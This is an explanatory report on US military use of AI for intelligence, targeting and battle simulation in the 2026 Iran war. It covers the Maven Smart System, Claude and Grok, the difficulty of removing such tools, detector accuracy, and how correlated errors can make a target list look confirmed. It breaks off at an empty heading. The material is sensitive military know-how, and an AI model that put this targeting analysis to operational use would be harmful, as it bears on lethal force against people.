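# Military reliance on AI for intelligence and targeting, and the difficulty of switching it off

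## What the tools are and what switching them off means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets and simulate possible battles, and they now do so during combat. Some of the newer tools use large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text that can summarise, answer questions and write. These tools save a headquarters time and staff. They also create dependence, because a staff that has organised its work around a tool may struggle to give it up, even after its government decides it must.

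In the best-known case, President Donald Trump ordered US agencies on Friday 27 February 2026 to stop using Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, after the company and the Pentagon fell out over the terms of the model's military use. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude in that attack for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026).

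### The evidence behind the report

The Journal relied on unnamed "people familiar with the matter", and Centcom declined to comment on the systems it was using. The sources used the present tense to describe the three purposes for which the command uses Claude in general. They did not describe how anyone used it on the day of the attack. Retellings soon confused general use with use in the attack. The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) states without qualification that Centcom employed Claude for planning, targeting support and simulations, well before it concedes that the details are not public and that Centcom "likely" reached the model through software from the data company Palantir.

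Other newsrooms found sources too. AllSides' *US military reportedly used Claude in Iran strikes despite Trump's ban* (2026) noted that Axios had reported the use of Claude. The Washington Post, in an account carried by The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), reported that Claude was used inside the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform on which US commands combine intelligence data and manage targets. It cited three people familiar with the system. Bloomberg's *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) cited people familiar with the campaign who said Claude had become central to it. These reports make Claude's presence hard to doubt, although readers can't tell how much the newsrooms' sources overlap. Claude's role is much less clear. Nobody has disclosed whether "target identification" meant flagging places to strike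 or estimating casualties, a gap that a column in Singapore's Business Times, *Claude AI helped bomb Iran. But how, exactly?* (2026), pointed out within days.

Officials have confirmed that the military uses AI tools but have given few details. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Centcom spokesman, told Manson that the command uses "a variety of AI tools" but would not name them. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) noted that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, praised such tools in a video on 11 March, also without naming any. In October 2026 a Pentagon official told the BBC, in an article that MyJoyOnline republished, that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", which confirms that it had used them but not what for.

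The most specific official statement comes from sworn testimony that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave in June 2026. He was supporting xAI, the company behind the Grok model, in a lawsuit over air pollution from the gas turbines that power its data centres. According to Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, he testified that Maven "enabled" US forces to send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Some headlines, including that of Sunil (2026), *Pentagon officials say Grok was used to fire 2,000 missiles at Iran*, overstated this as a claim that Grok had launched the missiles. Stanley praised Grok for the efficiency of the operation but, as C4ISRNet's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) noted, he did not explain how operators had used it. He also had a reason to play up Grok's importance,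 since he was arguing against the loss of its power supply. His testimony is good evidence that Maven had a part in the opening strikes and that Grok was running inside Maven by June, but it does not establish which model did what in the first four days.

The Pentagon had allowed itself six months to phase Claude out, so Centcom was within the permitted period when it kept using the model on the first day. The timing therefore doesn't show that Centcom tried to drop Claude and failed. The Journal's sources took the episode as a sign of how deeply operations had come to rely on the tools. They may well be right, but the evidence has to come from the months that followed.

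### Where the software sits in an attack

Militaries choose what to strike through a targeting cycle, the steps from finding a possible target to approving it, striking it and assessing the result. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the American version, drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets from satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources, and list off-limits places such as schools. A weapons specialist matches targets with available munitions, and a lawyer tells the commander what various strikes would entail. Planners turn the database into a war plan, which the operations staff use to write orders for the units. After the strikes, analysts assess the damage and the cycle starts again.

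The software that the Iran reports describe is a decision-support system in this cycle. It analyses data or recommends an action, and a person makes the decision. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It counts software that nominates targets, meaning that it formally proposes them for attack, as decision support, and a drone that flies and fights a whole engagement by itself as an autonomous weapon. Decision support is the older idea, and militaries and others have had such systems since the 1970s, when developers wrote long decision trees by hand. Machine learning later let developers train the software on data instead.

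Wood and colleagues insist on the distinction between autonomous weapons and decision support because an objection to one often fails against the other. The usual worry about an autonomous weapon is that no person decides, whereas the worry about decision support is that the software has framed the person's choice or that the person trusts it too readily. But campaigners at Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of human-rights groups, told Bloomberg that these systems leave a "dangerously thin" line between recommending a strike and carrying it out. The distinction also explains why Claude could be used in a war at all. Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons and to mass surveillance of Americans, and the Soufan Center concluded that the reported use in Iran did not necessarily conflict with either objection.

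### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 in the office of the under secretary of defense for intelligence and security, with a much smaller job. Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*, described its purpose as processing imagery and video from drones and other sensors and detecting possible threats. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had filmed more than the military's analysts could watch, and some cameras ran around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

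Google was an early partner in Maven. Its contract called for machine learning that could identify and classify objects in moving or still images, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. Google withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against military work. Palantir joined soon afterwards and has been the main industrial partner since. Maven therefore continued after losing a major supplier in its second year, when its task was still narrow.

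Under Palantir, the work grew from detecting objects in video to managing the whole targeting process on one screen. The Maven Smart System shows detections from Maven's image-recognition software on a map, alongside data from many other sources. Users can compare the aircraft or weapons available for a strike and then order the strike. Stanley said in March 2026 that staff had previously done this across "about eight or nine systems", moving detections from one to the next by hand.

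Responsibility inside the Pentagon also moved in 2022, when the department split the project between two agencies. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took the imagery work, and the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the licences and ran the text functions. Demarest reported that the transfer stalled for a time because Congress had not passed a full budget. Larger contracts followed. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that a five-year deal in May 2024 opened the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or for a function. By May 2025 the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had passed $1 billion.

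On 9 March 2026, ten days after the order against Claude, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg wrote that the Maven Smart System would become a program of record, which gives it a standing place in the Pentagon's budget. The Pentagon planned to keep Maven permanently while removing Claude from it. Its budget request for the 2027 fiscal year includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system for managing battles.

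Language models are a recent addition to these tools. Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring Claude to classified networks, and according to CSIS, Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models there. The Pentagon signed its own contract with Anthropic in July 2025, worth $200 million according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). The Journal also reported that US Southern Command used Claude through Palantir's software in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The Iran war was the first major war in which US forces used Claude. By June, Stanley counted four models that could support national security work, three of them equipped for top secret settings. He put Maven's use of such models on the top secret network at nearly two billion tokens a day, or up to six million pages of text.

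### Who uses these tools

CSIS lists the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, parts of the intelligence agencies and NATO allies among Maven's users. The total number of users is uncertain. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 in May 2025. CSIS's estimate of roughly 80,000 is an extrapolation from a claim by Palantir, a supplier, that the number has doubled every six months for over two years.

The US Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October 2026, according to Terrill's (2026) *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Until then, only selected units had access, and only through one classified network, according to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*. About 5,500 Marines had used the system by the summer. Some tools used in the Iran campaign were not part of Maven. In HeliOps' *AFSOC chief says AI tool a success during Epic Fury*, the head of Air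 Force Special Operations Command described a separate set of AI tools that moved top secret warnings about Iranian threats to drone crews, work that had taken people 20 to 30 minutes.

Allies differ on whether to adopt Maven. NATO bought it in March 2025 for the headquarters of its supreme commander in Europe and declared it fully capable in June 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026). Several European armed forces also use it, according to UA.News' *Palantir says it cannot shut down Maven for NATO headquarters*. Poland signed a contract in November 2026, according to Adamowski's *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026). The $300 million deal covers every branch of the Polish military, according to Udinmwen's *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (2026). Germany and France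 have declined to adopt Maven for their own forces because they do not want to depend on an American company. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads Germany's cyber command, ruled out giving a contractor's staff access to national military data, and France has built its own service, Arcadia.

### The model and the platform around it

Claude is a language model and Maven is a software platform, though news reports often use the names interchangeably. Claude takes in text and produces text. Maven is the software around the model, and it holds the data, user accounts, permissions and workflows (fixed series of automated tasks). It uses a layer that Palantir calls its Artificial Intelligence Platform to send requests to whichever language model the operator has installed. Palantir's commercial customers can pick a model from a catalogue, but the choice is far narrower on classified networks because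 each model needs lengthy integration work before anyone may use it there.

Defense One used this structure to argue that Claude was an add-on to Maven, not a necessary part. The functions that fuse data and assess strike damage predate language models, and Palantir's layer gave access to other models before Claude reached the classified networks. According to Joshi, Claude helped coordinate the other modules, rather like a sophisticated interface, and did not recommend targets directly.

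People who had worked with the system describe a larger role for the model. Manson's sources called it central to the operations. An official at the geospatial agency told her, for her book *Project Maven*, that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The BBC's sources said that analysts fed data from Maven into Claude and other models to identify possible targets. The Washington Post's account doesn't resolve the disagreement, at least as summarised in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. The summary says that "the system" suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates and priorities, without separating Claude's contribution from that of the older parts of Maven.

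Both positions can be true. A platform may run without its language model but much more slowly, and commanders who have planned around the faster pace will feel the loss. Removing Maven is a different problem from removing Claude, because it takes away the system in which staff do their work, whereas removing Claude leaves the data, accounts and screens in place.

### Three meanings of "switching off"

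People who call a military tool impossible to switch off may mean that nobody can stop it today, that no other supplier's product can replace it, or that the staff can no longer do the job without it. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true of a tool while another is false. For example, an administrator might block every request to a model within minutes but then wait months for a substitute.

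Halting means stopping a running tool at once. The user may order the stop, or a supplier or government may impose it from outside. Ukraine experienced an imposed halt in October 2026, when terminals for Starshield, a military satellite service that runs over SpaceX's Starlink network, stopped working on fast-moving platforms. This hampered the drones Ukraine launches against Russian attacks. American officials, Ukrainian officials and SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, gave conflicting explanations for the cut. Starshield is a communications service, not a decision-support system, but the case is still a good example of a halt because the service failed during operations and its users had no say in the timing. The episode alarmed Maven's European customers enough that Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, assured them that the system has "no kill switches". That is a supplier's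 claim about its own product, and it addresses only a halt from outside, not whether a customer could manage without Maven.

Replacing means swapping one supplier's model for another's while the work continues, as happened when the Pentagon removed Claude from Maven. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the removal on 27 February 2026 and set a deadline in late August. The Pentagon announced in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, and by then it was using other companies' models. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools are "not just plug and play". The Pentagon made the replacement despite the difficulty, and never had to give up Maven to do it.

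Doing without means giving up the software's function and either doing the work by hand or not doing it at all. For targeting, the standard comparison comes from exercises of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, in which a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites this result as the case for spreading such software to other tasks. The result also suggests that a corps that gave up the software but wanted to keep the pace would need well over a thousand more trained people, whom it no longer has in post. The figure is rough, since it compares an exercise with a war and counts staff without comparing the quality of the targets. It also applies to the most demanding task. The Marine Corps has replaced its manual procedure for situation reports with a Maven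 application, but Marines could presumably go back to filing the reports by hand if they lost it.

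## How sensor data and reports become a target list

A headquarters that gave up the Maven Smart System would have to work by hand through every step between a sensor's picture and a strike. Nobody has published a record of one target passing through all those steps in combat. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) gives the closest account, which describes an exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in the summer of 2020. An AI program scanned satellite images and suggested a target, soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps confirmed that it was a decommissioned tank, and the system sent a message to a Himars, a wheeled rocket launcher. Maven has gained many functions since then, so reconstructing the present sequence requires combining that account with public demonstrations, Palantir's documentation and reporting from Ukraine and Iran.

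### One launcher, from image to strike

The table traces a hypothetical target, a truck carrying a ballistic missile and parked near a town, through Maven. A step is marked "documented" if someone with access to the system has publicly described it, and "inferred" if it follows from the software's known functions but no public account describes it.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Evidence |
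|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Satellite, drone, radar and infrared sensing | Images with a time and place | Documented |
| Detection | Images | A labelled box around the truck | Documented |
| Matching | The box, intercepted signals, reports, lists of protected sites | One map that shows them together | Shared map documented; the rule for linking records to one truck inferred |
| Summary | Detections and documents | A text about the truck and its movements | General functions documented; use on single targets inferred |
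| Nomination | The detection and supporting evidence | A formal proposal to attack | Documented in exercises |
| Weapon matching | The truck's location, nearby aircraft and launchers | A ranked list of options | Documented in demonstrations |
| Approval | The proposal and the options | An order or a refusal | Documented in exercises; practice in Iran undisclosed |
| Strike | The order and coordinates | An attack | Documented in exercises |
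| Damage assessment | New images | A record of the result | Documented; how far software judges the damage is unclear |

The truck enters the system as part of an image. Centcom's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. An executive at Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Radar and infrared sensors help when cloud hides the ground. An image records only one moment, so if the truck drives off an hour later, every step that follows will use an outdated location.

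Software then searches the images for objects to label. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, describes this task as Maven's core function. Developers train each detection algorithm on labelled images, perhaps 10,000 of them according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book. The algorithm learns which visual patterns tend to go with the label "launcher", and when it detects a similar pattern, it draws a yellow box on the user's screen. The box means only that something in the image resembles the launchers in the training set, so the object could be a decoy or a lorry with a long load.

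Analysts therefore look on Maven's map for other evidence about the same place, such as intercepted signals, ground radar and documents. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that before such software, people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. The map also outlines friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

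A radio signal from the truck's position would strengthen the case that it belongs to a missile unit. A person or a software rule has to decide whether the signal and the box refer to the same vehicle, and no public source explains how Maven's users do this. Records can also be out of date, and faster software only brings them to the analyst sooner. A database may still list a garage as a missile depot two years after the unit left, and a clinic that opened last month may not have a blue outline yet.

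Language models come in at about this point. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency, told Manson that they can absorb thousands of detections and pick out patterns over time. One such pattern might be the truck returning to the same tunnel every third night. Palantir's documentation also describes Maven Threads, a tool for analysing documents that users upload. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that language models were speeding up the processes around a decision rather than finding targets in images.

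An AI summary can contain invented details or omit real ones. For example, a report that a launcher "may have left the tunnel on Tuesday" could be summarized as "left the tunnel on Tuesday". Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?* that AI errors are often plausible but false outputs, not obvious failures. Omissions are probably harder to catch than inventions. An analyst can check a suspicious claim against its source, but to find what is missing she has to read the sources herself, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

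The truck becomes a formal target only when someone nominates it. Software can suggest targets in bulk, as Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems reportedly have in Gaza, but in the US exercises, staff still filtered the candidates down to lawful targets and ranked them. A nomination needs a precise location, and Maven's record of providing one is uneven. In 2022 the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to pass "points of interest" to Ukraine, a term that kept the information just short of the legal definition of a target. Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that these points often included an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. The corps sent 267 points on its busiest day, though it usually sent far fewer per day.

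Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* puts the error at up to 50 metres and treats it as a software flaw. Some of the imprecision may have been deliberate, given the careful wording. Either way, a 50-metre error matters a great deal for a satellite-guided missile, because it flies to a set of coordinates without detecting the truck itself.

Next, a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or launchers that could attack. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. An aircraft that has already left the area may still top the list if its recorded position is out of date. The ranking also covers only the factors built into it, so the staff must still assess whether a given weapon would damage the houses next to the truck.

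People make two different decisions in this sequence. An analyst confirms that the box contains a launcher. A commander then approves or refuses the attack based on that label, the law, orders and the risk to civilians. How much either person can check is in dispute. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses told Congress in September 2026, months after a strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab, that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control. One reason for that worry is automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants.

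Once a commander approves, the coordinates go to the unit that will fire. In a recent exercise in the corps's Scarlet Dragon series, a Himars unit received targeting data through Maven while it practised deploying from a transport plane, according to the Pentagon. C4ISRNET reported in August 2024 that the corps could pass on a target in under a minute. That figure covers only one handover. The whole process, from the first image to the explosion, may take far longer, and the truck can leave at any point during it.

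After the strike, users watch the site through the same sensors and store their assessment in Maven. Recognition can fail at this stage too. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the algorithms struggled in Ukraine to recognize Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. An algorithm with that weakness could overlook a burnt-out launcher or flag it again as a working one. The staff might then attack a wreck, or report two launchers destroyed when there was only one.

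### How accurate the detections are

The best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts dates from 2024. In tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, while analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps were correct 84 percent of the time. Most readers know these figures from articles such as *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which took them from Bloomberg. The article does not give the number of images, the kinds of object or the weather, or explain whether Maven missed the other 40 percent of objects or mislabelled them. A commander would want to know both error rates, because missing a launcher leaves it able to fire and mislabelling a lorry may get its driver killed.

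The Maven team sent its first algorithm overseas in December 2017 to analyse video from small ScanEagle drones. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reported that after a week of combat trials the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong during its early use in Somalia. These figures could both be true, because they may measure different things. An algorithm may recognise most of the vehicles in a video and still put boxes around so many rocks and shadows that most of its boxes are mistakes.

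Accuracy also depends heavily on location. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty ground. At the start of the war in Ukraine, the algorithms were not adapted to snow or tanks. Manson wrote that the corps called cloud companies for better algorithms and had them retrained overnight, partly on images of the long Russian column outside Kyiv.

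More recent claims are favourable but vague. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improved accuracy, "to meet or exceed" human performance, among the programme's successes, but does not describe the tests behind that claim. CSIS judged that Maven as a whole had improved dramatically since 2024, and improvement is likely, since developers have had years of new data and feedback. The 60 percent figure probably describes software that the military has since replaced, but no comparable figure for the newer software is public, so nobody outside the government can work out how well the detectors performed over Iran.

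Soldiers have sometimes switched the detectors off because they were inaccurate. Special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven, reports that users in the corps later disabled algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had fallen. In one case soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm worse, and worked with its developers to improve it. These soldiers could still judge the output themselves and had other ways to look at the images. A staff that has lost either would find it harder to switch a detector off.

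### Why a confirmed target may not be confirmed

Even a detector with much better accuracy than the published figures would produce many false targets, because most of the objects it scans are not launchers. For example, suppose an area contains 10,000 vehicles and other objects, of which 100 are missile launchers. A detector that finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else would flag 90 launchers and 99 other objects.

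The detector flags 90 of the 100 launchers and misses 10. It also flags 1 percent of the 9,900 other objects, which adds 99 false alarms. Of the 189 entries on the resulting list, only 48 percent are launchers. Somebody who heard that the detector "finds 90 percent" and "makes mistakes 1 percent of the time" would probably expect far fewer false alarms.

Bad conditions quickly make this worse. If snow raised the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 3 percent, the detector would flag 297 harmless objects, and fewer than a quarter of the entries would be launchers. The share of launchers also falls when there are fewer of them to find. With only 10 in the area and the original error rates, the detector would flag 9 of them and about 100 other objects.

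This is why analysts look for a second source. Suppose they check all 189 entries against an intelligence database, which confirms 90 percent of the real launchers and 5 percent of the false alarms. That leaves 81 launchers and about 5 false alarms, so 94 percent of the list is now correct. The check also removes 9 real launchers, so the list now misses 19 out of 100. Most commanders would accept that loss if the alternative were to bomb 99 harmless objects.

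The database removes 95 percent of the false alarms only if its errors are independent of the detector's, meaning that an error by one doesn't make an error by the other more or less likely. For an object that is not a launcher, the chance that both are wrong is then 1 percent times 5 percent, or one in 2,000. With 9,900 such objects, that gives the 5 false alarms.

Suppose the detector and the database both draw on the same mistaken report. Years ago, an informant described a type of fuel lorry as a missile launcher. The people who labelled the training images relied on his report, so the detector learned to flag these lorries. Somebody also entered the report in the database. When an analyst looks up a flagged lorry, the entry seems to confirm the detection, so one mistake looks like two separate findings.

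The number of false targets left on the list depends on how many of the 99 false alarms are fuel lorries. If a share *s* of them are lorries, the database confirms all the lorries and 5 percent of the other false alarms, which leaves 99 × (*s* + 0.05 × (1 − *s*)) false targets.

| Share of false alarms that come from the shared report | Launchers left | False targets left | Share of the list that is correct |
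|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 5 | 94% |
| 10% | 81 | 14 | 85% |
| 50% | 81 | 52 | 61% |
| All | 81 | 99 | 45% |

A small overlap causes much of the harm. If only one false alarm in ten comes from the shared report, the number of false targets nearly triples. In the last row, checking the database has made the list slightly worse, because it has removed real launchers and no false ones. Yet every remaining entry now appears to have a second source, so a commander may trust it more than he would have trusted the detector alone.

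The numbers are invented, but Maven's design allows such errors to arise in several ways. Two data feeds may pass on the same original observation, so having many feeds does not guarantee many independent sources. A language model could also combine a detection and a report into a fluent paragraph that a hurried reader mistakes for new evidence. An analyst can guard against this only if each entry shows where it came from and she has time to check.

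### Twenty people against two thousand

Probasco claims that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 targeting cell, which had a staff of 2,000. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history.

Her study examined how the corps had managed to build Maven. It was not designed to test the system, and she left out details of how Maven operated because it was still in use. Her team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched a development exercise in June 2023. The interviewees spoke without attribution, and many had helped build or sell Maven.

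The result comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which begin with simple simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The targeting staff are not under attack during an exercise, and the organisers know in advance what the targets are. Probasco does not define "matching the performance". It could refer to the number of targets, the time each one took or the share identified correctly, and the value of the comparison depends on which. The headcounts may not be comparable either, because software engineers from the companies worked beside the soldiers during exercises and deployments.

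Later publications have repeated the comparison, but they rely on the same assessment. CSIS quotes Probasco's passage. Kahn and colleagues also cite her study, and describe the 2,000 as support staff whom the earlier cell needed to function. They add that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100.

It is still useful evidence. Probasco describes the process without Maven as manual and prone to error, with staff collecting data, seeking permission and matching munitions separately. Software that joins those tasks would plausibly let far fewer people do the work, even if the true ratio is well below a hundred to one. She also reports that the army next wants to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. Split equally among 20 people, that would be one decision per person every 72 seconds.

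### A thousand targets in a day

On 2 March 2026 General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, according to the Pentagon news service's report of the briefing (Lopez 2026, *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*). The number soon became the main public measure of AI's abilities in war. CSIS wrote that the United States had used Maven to help strike those targets and called this a tenfold increase over what had been possible before. The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* credited AI systems with making the faster pace possible. Later accounts also linked the number to Claude. George Washington University told journalists on 5 March that Claude had helped to strike 1,000 targets, but added that the Pentagon had not clarified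 how it was using the model.

In his account of the first day, Caine instead described the operation as the culmination of months, and in some cases years, of planning "against this particular target set", and said the opening salvos had hit hundreds of preplanned targets. The targets Centcom listed fit that description. According to Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026), they included Revolutionary Guard headquarters, air defence systems, missile sites, communications facilities, ships and submarines. Headquarters buildings do not move, and the United States had been watching Iran's for years. Staff could have chosen many of these targets long before the war, with or without AI.

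The figure is a count of what US forces hit, so it does not show how many targets AI found. A long period of planning does not rule out AI either, because Centcom had Maven well before the war, and analysts may have used it to find or update the targets that Caine called preplanned. Maven could also have helped assign aircraft and weapons to a finished list, which would make it important to the pace of the attack even if it found no targets. Separating these contributions would require the Pentagon to release the date each target joined the list and the source that first identified it.

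Comparisons with earlier wars don't settle the matter. The Verge describes the first day as nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003, which took place before Maven existed. If US forces could strike more than half as many targets then, CSIS's tenfold increase cannot refer simply to the number of targets a military can hit in a day. Ethics Unwrapped notes that US forces struck more targets in Iran in 100 hours than the coalition against the Islamic State did in its first six months. But the coalition was looking for scattered fighters, while the attack on Iran began with a state's military bases, so the two wars differed in much more than software.

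Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers at Newcastle University, nevertheless said that the attack would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" in that form without AI, according to Angelo (2026), in *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*. Jones may be right about the speed of coordination, but he was speaking in the first days of the war and based his judgement on the scale of the strikes. He did not describe how Centcom had produced its target list.

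The count over the following days is consistent with a prepared list, though it is weak evidence. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* reported Centcom's total after two days, which suggests that the second day added far fewer targets than the first. The drop could mean that staff had worked through much of a prepared list, that crews needed to rest and rearm, or that the count was slow. The pace then recovered, and Manson put the total at about 6,000 after ten days.

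The later stages of the war are probably better evidence about Maven than the first day. According to Joint Base San Antonio, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets over 38 days, and Caine said that 4,000 of them were dynamic, meaning that they emerged when aircraft were already in the air. Typically, a mobile launcher leaves its tunnel, and staff have to find it, check it and assign a weapon while it is in the open. The XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven for this work, and Manson has reported that it played a part in such work during the Iran war. Even so, a drone pilot or an intercepted call could have led to any of those 4,000 targets, and the other 9,000 include an unknown number that analysts found after the war began but before the aircraft took off.

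## How AI is used to simulate battles and draft plans

A commander with a list of confirmed targets still has to work out which to strike first, how the enemy may respond and whether the force has enough missiles for the following week. Staffs work on these questions by drafting plans and testing them in wargames, and AI tools now do part of both jobs. Reports on the Iran strikes said Claude was used to simulate battle scenarios, which can mean calculating how a fight would go, having a language model draft and compare plans, or having one play the enemy. Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 13)* reports that William Marcellino, a wargaming researcher, fears people are losing the distinction between wargaming and simulation as they add AI to both.

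### Calculating a battle, drafting a plan and playing the enemy

To simulate a battle, an analyst enters each side's forces and positions, the range of every sensor and the chance that each weapon hits. The software moves the forces in small time steps, works out who can detect whom and draws a random number to decide whether each shot hits. It then repeats the simulation with new random numbers, often thousands of times, because the result of a single run may depend on luck. The analyst then checks how often each side won and what it lost.

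Suppose four missiles fly at a radar, and each has a 50 percent chance of getting past the defences. At least one gets through unless all four fail, so the attack succeeds 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94 percent, of the time. A simulation run ten thousand times would reproduce that figure to within about half a percentage point. But if the true chance for each missile is 20 percent, the attack succeeds only 59 percent of the time. More runs wouldn't correct the error, because it comes from the probability the analyst entered.

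To draft a plan with a language model, a planner uploads the order from the higher headquarters, intelligence reports and a list of available forces. The model summarises the task, notes limits such as closed airspace and drafts several alternative plans, which the military calls courses of action. It can then score each one for speed, risk and expected losses, though it may do so without calculating how combat would unfold. A plan can be well written but unworkable, for example because it sends ships to a port that is too shallow for them.

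A model that plays the enemy receives a role, such as the leader of a rival state, and a description of that leader's goals, forces and knowledge. Each turn the model picks a move, an umpire (a person, another model or a combat simulation) decides the outcome, and the model receives the new situation. The game shows how this model plays that leader under those instructions, but the real leader may behave quite differently.

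Developers are now combining these methods. GenWar Sim, from the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) at Johns Hopkins University, links a language model to AFSIM, a physics-based combat simulation. A player types an intended move in plain English, the model converts it into instructions, and AFSIM calculates the result. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim*, even novices can explore many courses of action this way. The company Scale AI says its agents for military planning are meant to run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to test a plan. These agents are programs built on language models that carry out a series of steps by themselves.

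The link to AFSIM is a real improvement because it replaces an invented outcome with a calculated one. But the model has to translate an order to "hold the strait" into positions, ranges and rules for opening fire, and it can make mistakes. If it picks a rule that the planner never intended, AFSIM will accurately calculate the outcome of a different battle from the one the planner had in mind.

### The Iran war

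Nobody has said publicly which of these things Centcom did with Claude. Simulating battle scenarios could mean a planner asking for a list of ways Iran might retaliate, or an analyst setting up ten thousand runs of a missile defence simulation. Centcom has not released any scenarios or results, so outsiders can't compare a forecast with what happened or tell whether any simulation affected a decision.

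Most of the planning tools on record for the war concern transport. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, interviewed the chief data and AI officer of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the other commands. Technical specialists sat with the command's operators and built about 33 applications in the first two weeks, all connected to Maven, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. One summarised the previous day's aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, work that had taken four to five person-hours. Another combined data on munitions use to anticipate demand. About half of the applications are still in use.

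These figures come from one official, who added that many details of other tools are classified. Still, the command can check a forecast of munitions demand. If the software predicts that a base will need 200 missiles next week, the staff will know in a week how accurate the forecast was.

### Thunderforge and the wargaming laboratories

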